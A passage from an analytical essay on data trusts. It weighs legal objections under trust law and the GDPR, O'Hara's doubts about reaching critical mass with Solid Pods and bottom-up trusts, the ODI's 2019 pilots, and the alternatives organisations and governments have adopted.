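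The ODI's advisers therefore went too far in ruling out trusts of data altogether. But the argument from contracts helps hospitals and companies more than it helps individuals. In a bottom-up data trust, the trustee has to exercise people's rights under the GDPR, and McFarlane thought this would work only if people could assign those rights, which he called "a big 'if'". Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that it does not mention the rights to see, move or erase data, and concede that a trustee could exercise these only if the law changed. They think a national parliament could make the change without breaching EU law, since companies' obligations would stay the same.

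English courts sometimes allow a trust of a right that its holder cannot transfer. In a dispute between the boxing promoters Don King and Frank Warren, the Court of Appeal accepted a trust of contracts for personal services. However, Lau and colleagues note that only the person who already has such a right can be its trustee. If the same rule applied to GDPR rights, each patient would be the trustee of her own, and an independent trustee still could not use them. A company offering to exercise people's rights for them would face the same problem. In June 2021 the Data Trusts Initiative (2021), a research programme, still listed as a research question whether the GDPR lets people mandate their rights to a trust.

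### Whether a steward needs a trustee's duties

The ODI's advisers had two further objections, both about what trustees owe to others. The first was that a trustee must act for the beneficiaries, and so could not allow a use that helped only the wider public. They thought charitable trusts, which exist to benefit the public, would suit only a minority of cases. Lau and colleagues reply that charity law is broader than this suggests, because useful research counts as a charitable purpose if the results are published and the public benefits. For example, a bird charity could put decades of sightings into a trust for researchers to consult. The trust could still be charitable if a company later made money from the published findings.

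A charitable trust solves the problem of public benefit but gives individuals less power to enforce it. The Attorney General or a body such as the Charity Commission can enforce the trust, but people who merely benefit from its work cannot. If the asthma project became a charitable trust and its trustees ignored the patients' wishes, the patients could complain to the regulator but could not sue as beneficiaries.

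The advisers also objected that commercial organisations would not want to be trustees, because trustees may not profit from their position unless the terms allow it. This objection is weaker than the first, since a trustee can also be a beneficiary. Lau and colleagues describe a possible commercial data trust between a mobile phone company, which knows where people go, and a transport company, which knows when its trains are full. Both give rights of access to their data to a jointly owned trustee company. The trustee passes these rights on to other companies the two partners own, which build apps and timetabling software, and the partners share the profits.

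This arrangement is a valid legal trust, but its beneficiaries are the phone company and the transport company. The trustee owes nothing under trust law to the passengers whose journeys are in the data. The trustee also takes instructions from the two partners, so it lacks the independence that the ODI requires. Trust law requires a steward to be loyal to the beneficiaries the settlors name. If the settlors do not name the data subjects, O'Hara's standards may protect those people better than a trustee's duties.

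Trust law offers more when the data subjects are the beneficiaries. A court can supervise the trustee and intervene, and Delacroix and Lawrence doubt that a contract or company could easily reproduce this. Hardinges notes that UK Biobank, which looks after genetic data and samples from about half a million people, is a charitable company whose directors also have the duties of charity trustees. This gives some support to the ODI's view that other legal forms can impose fiduciary duties too. But the directors owe those duties to the charity and its purposes, so a participant who objects to a decision is in much the same position as the asthma patients.

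O'Hara's model does not need trust law to make developers behave well, because a steward can check and exclude them under a contract. Data subjects need further protection in case the steward fails them. A trust with data subjects as beneficiaries would give them a claim against the steward, and so could a contract that expressly gave them a right to enforce it. O'Hara's thesis is compatible with either arrangement, but also with a data trust that gives data subjects no such claim.

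Data subjects might instead sue together after a breach. In *Vidal-Hall v Google* (2015), the Court of Appeal allowed people to claim compensation for distress even if they had lost no money, which made such cases more realistic. In 2021, however, the Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users because the claimant had not shown what each user had suffered. Even a successful claim comes after the misuse, whereas a trustee can refuse access before it happens.

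## Whether data trusts can work at scale: O'Hara's later doubts and the evidence

To prevent misuse of their data, people must either control access themselves or have someone do it for them. O'Hara examined both approaches in *Privacy, privacy-enhancing technologies & the individual*, a March 2022 report for the Web Science Trust. He thought data protection rights had not corrected the imbalance between individuals and the largest technology companies. Several projects had therefore tried to add to those rights so that people could police the use of their data. O'Hara concentrated on Solid, a decentralised data platform, and bottom-up data trusts.

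O'Hara argued that structural impediments make it hard for a thriving and diverse range of Solid apps or data trusts to reach critical mass, and that this problem had long troubled attempts to empower individuals in this way. Critical mass is the point at which enough people take part that others find it worth joining and growth sustains itself. This objection is separate from the legal ones, because a trust of data rights could be upheld in court and still fail if too few people joined it.

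### Solid and the problem of critical mass

Tim Berners-Lee started Solid to separate people's data from the apps that use it. The Open Data Institute explains that a user opens an account with a provider she chooses and receives an online store called a Pod. By default, no other service can read it. A runner could keep her heart-rate records in a Pod and allow a training app to read them. If she changed apps, she could withdraw the old app's permission and let the new one use the same records.

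People have good reasons to want this control. Schneier on Security's *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency* (2025) cites a 2019 audit which found that at least 40 per cent of the personal attributes supplied by data brokers were "not at all" accurate. People have lost housing, jobs and loans because of such errors. Someone who keeps a reliable copy of her own data can correct them more easily, although a Pod does not make a broker delete the copy it already has.

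The idea is also older than Solid. *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (2012) traces it to the late 1990s, when companies known as "infomediaries" proposed to store consumers' data and help them negotiate contracts for its use. Some people hoped that such contracts would make privacy law unnecessary. After privacy failures at Facebook and Google, supporters gave more than $200,000 through Kickstarter to Diaspora, a decentralised social network. None of these projects displaced the large platforms.

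A simple model helps to explain why. Berners-Lee has compared Solid to networks that follow Metcalfe's law, as Zhao (2025), in *Design issues in the new year*, reports. According to this law, the total value V of a network rises with the square of the number of users n:

V = kn²

Under Metcalfe's law, each user's share of the network's value is kn, where k is a constant and n is the number of users. If joining takes time and trouble that a person values at c, she gains from it only when kn is greater than c, or when n is greater than c/k. If k is one penny and c is £50, joining is worthwhile only once the network has more than 5,000 users, so the first 5,000 must have some other reason to join.

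App developers also have little reason to support Pods while few people own one, and people have little reason to open a Pod while few apps support them. An established platform avoids this problem because it already has users and developers.

Pods can also be hard to use safely. In *Confused by SOLID* (2024), the technologist Leigh Dodds pointed out that users could control access to a whole file but not to the individual pieces of information in it. The app that created the file determines what it contains. A runner who shares a training log with a friend might not realise that it also records where each run began, and so reveals her home address. Dodds thought a hosted product designed for consumers would speed up adoption, but Solid's core still needed a lot of work, in his view.

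Later evidence fits O'Hara's prediction. Carmichael, Wendy Hall and Boniface (2023) found in *Personal Data Store Ecosystems in Health and Social Care* that personal data stores, including Solid, were not yet widely used. They noted that people had made little use of their legal right to move data between services, on which such stores partly depend. A usability study, *Solid-Enabled Personal Online Data Stores* (2024), still described adoption as "in its infancy", despite interest from the BBC and the Flemish government. In October 2024 the Open Data Institute, an established organisation, took over the stewardship of Solid, but this did not give the project a large body of users.

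### Whether a trustee would help

A data trust addresses one weakness of Solid, which leaves each person to make every decision. *Can we trust trust-based data governance models* estimates that about 5,000 organisations process an average citizen's data. Checking each one for ten minutes would take her more than 100 eight-hour days. The paper adds that well-educated people would protect themselves better than people who are already marginalised. A trustee could check each organisation once on behalf of all the members.

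But the trustee also needs members. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted people to choose among many bottom-up data trusts with different aims, which makes it harder for any one trust to grow. Suppose 200,000 customers of a supermarket are willing to join a trust, and running one costs £500,000 a year. A single trust would cost each member £2.50 a year and could threaten to withdraw 200,000 records. If the same people split equally among 40 trusts, each trust would have 5,000 members paying £100 a year, and the supermarket could ignore any one of them with little loss.

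Trusts could reduce the problem by sharing staff and software or by bargaining together. A foundation or government could also fund their early years. However, a trust that relies on one funder may find it harder to stay independent, and trusts that always bargain together offer their members less choice. It is therefore much harder to achieve the diverse and thriving range of data trusts that O'Hara requires than to keep one trust going.

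### How far the doubts reach O'Hara's own model

O'Hara's 2022 argument is about trusts that individuals join as beneficiaries, whereas his 2019 thesis also covered arrangements between organisations. The asthma project had only four partners. A hospital that joins may bring the records of 50,000 patients under one agreement, without anyone recruiting them one at a time. A project like this could be useful even if no other data trust existed.

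A data trust made up of organisations also needs a minimum number of members. Developers will accept O'Hara's extra constraints only if the data are worth having, and a hospital may hesitate to pay for lawyers and secure systems until other hospitals have joined. Such a trust needs fewer members than a bottom-up trust, but each organisation takes longer to persuade.

The 2022 doubts also matter to the 2019 model because a bottom-up data trust could have negotiated with the hospitals as the patients' representative, which O'Hara's standards did not require them to have. If such trusts rarely attract enough members, the asthma project cannot rely on one being available. It would have to appoint a representative itself or give patients seats on the body that decides about access.

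### The three pilots of 2019

The ODI's three short pilots tested arrangements between organisations more directly. The ODI commissioned Mark Bunting, a policy adviser, and Suzannah Lansdell, a specialist in public dialogue, to study how the pilots might make decisions. Bunting and Lansdell (2019) concluded in *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* that all three pilots still needed to settle their purposes.

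The wildlife pilot, which the ODI ran with the conservation technology group WILDLABS Tech Hub, looked at two uses of data. In one, researchers and charities would share photographs of animals and animal products to train recognition software, so that a border officer could identify an illegal shipment with a smartphone. The ODI thought a data trust suited this case because the academics who collected the images and the developers who wanted them had conflicting interests, and both might accept an independent trustee's decision.

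The other use involved camera traps and sound recordings. The UK government's *Digital revolution to use the power of data* described software that would detect gunshots, or the underwater noise of illegal fishing boats, and immediately alert rangers. Bunting and Lansdell report that the more immediate opportunity was for cloud companies to host open data for free. It was unclear whether a data trust would add anything.

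For the food waste pilot, the ODI worked with WRAP, an organisation that campaigns against waste. Manufacturers and retailers define and measure food waste differently, so it is hard to track through a supply chain. The pilot team asked whether a data trust could help to measure it consistently. According to the ODI report quoted by Tech Monitor (2019), too few companies that held data could spare the time to take part. Several schemes for sharing such data already existed in the UK, and Bunting and Lansdell could not tell whether the benefits of a data trust would outweigh its costs and risks.

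The Greenwich pilot covered transport and heating. The transport project concerned coach parking and spaces for electric vehicles, and would have combined data from parking sensors with commercially sensitive data from car clubs and charging-point suppliers. The heating project concerned sensors in a block of council-owned flats, where better control of the communal heating system might save energy. Heating data can reveal when someone is at home, so residents have more at stake than drivers looking for a parking space. Involve's *Could "data trusts" increase trust in data* describes how the organisation asked Londoners about their hopes and fears for such a data trust.

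None of the pilots had produced a working data trust when they ended. The ODI drew up next steps for London, and a programme leader at WILDLABS was still looking for money to set up a wildlife data trust. The pilots could not test O'Hara's prediction about access because no trustee had yet admitted or refused anyone.

They did produce evidence about how much work it takes to set up a data trust. Hall and Pesenti had hoped for a repeatable framework, but Bunting and Lansdell found limits to how far data trusts could standardise their decisions. Each trust had to work out its own purpose, values and safeguards with the people involved. Many data providers wanted to control how others used their data. If the asthma project let every hospital veto each use, adding a tenth hospital would bring in more records but also make a refusal more likely. If the trustees made those decisions instead, some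 hospitals might not join.

The legal work also grows with the number of providers. The ODI's lawyers advised that each provider must check data protection law, duties of confidence, intellectual property rights and its contracts with third parties. A standard agreement shortens this work, but a hospital, for example, would still have to check what it promised suppliers in old contracts.

The strong interest the ODI reported is weak evidence that organisations would use a data trust, since expressing interest takes little effort and the food companies had not found time even for a pilot. A year later, Hardinges acknowledged that much of the demand had been "top down", from people with large policy aims such as correcting imbalances of power. He wanted research on whether citizens would support a data trust in a particular place, and whether anyone was willing and able to serve as a trustee.

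### What people built instead

By 2020 people were often asking the ODI to name an existing data trust. Hardinges replied with a list of organisations that resembled one. HiLo, for example, collects data from about 3,500 ships and uses it to advise the maritime industry on safety. The Creative Diversity Network publishes diversity data it receives from British broadcasters. Hardinges thought that some such organisations differed from proposed data trusts mainly because they owed no fiduciary duties, and suggested asking their contributors whether they felt these duties were missing.

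HiLo counts against the claim that organisations will not share data without a fiduciary steward. A common interest in preventing accidents was apparently enough to persuade its members to share theirs. UK Biobank also reached a large scale, but it asked people to contribute to medical research, not to let it manage all their data. Both had a definite purpose before they had much data, whereas the people running the ODI's pilots were still looking for one.

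Surveys abroad found a similar mixture. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international group of governments and experts, commissioned the ODI and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, to study data trusts. They collected the experiences of 45 practitioners and researchers, and Aapti also compared the law in 11 jurisdictions, as GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* explains. Several working projects perform some functions of a data trust without meeting the definition of one. Driver's Seat, a co-operative, pooled data from drivers who work through apps. MIDATA, also a co-operative, holds health data in Switzerland, and Open Humans lets people offer their data to researchers.

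Delacroix and Lawrence's supporters have tried to build trusts closer to the original idea. The Data Trusts Initiative funds research and pilot projects with a donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to *Data Trusts Initiative*, a page by the Cambridge machine-learning group ML@CL. In one project, in the Devon fishing town of Brixham, the organisers wanted a new civic institution to manage data for the community. A town is a sensible place to start because its residents already share interests, and a data trust could be useful to them without attracting members elsewhere. A grant can pay for the design and first meetings, but someone must later pay the trustee.

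Other British plans kept the name or the idea but moved away from trust law. The Food Standards Agency published legal advice on a possible Food Data Trust. The advice set out options for a company, contracts with data providers and users, and compliance with competition law. At Southampton, a group that included Hall and Stalla-Bourdillon proposed the Social Data Foundation, which would link health and social care records under an independent steward. They gave a detailed design and worked through a test case, but did not show that it led to wider data sharing.

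Governments can also compel organisations to share data. In 2019 the ODI suggested that they might sometimes fund data trusts or make them mandatory, and Hardinges later noted proposals to impose them on large platforms. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows British ministers to require data sharing without relying on data trusts. They can set up "smart data" schemes, in which a business must pass a customer's data to an authorised third party if the customer asks. For public-sector data, the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 relied on a planned National Data Library.

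Compelling companies to share data makes critical mass much easier to reach, because a bank or energy supplier cannot wait to see whether its competitors join. But it also weakens the incentive on which O'Hara's 2019 argument depended, because a developer who can obtain data through a statutory scheme has less need to impress the company that holds it. The regulator that authorises developers has to insist on good conduct instead.
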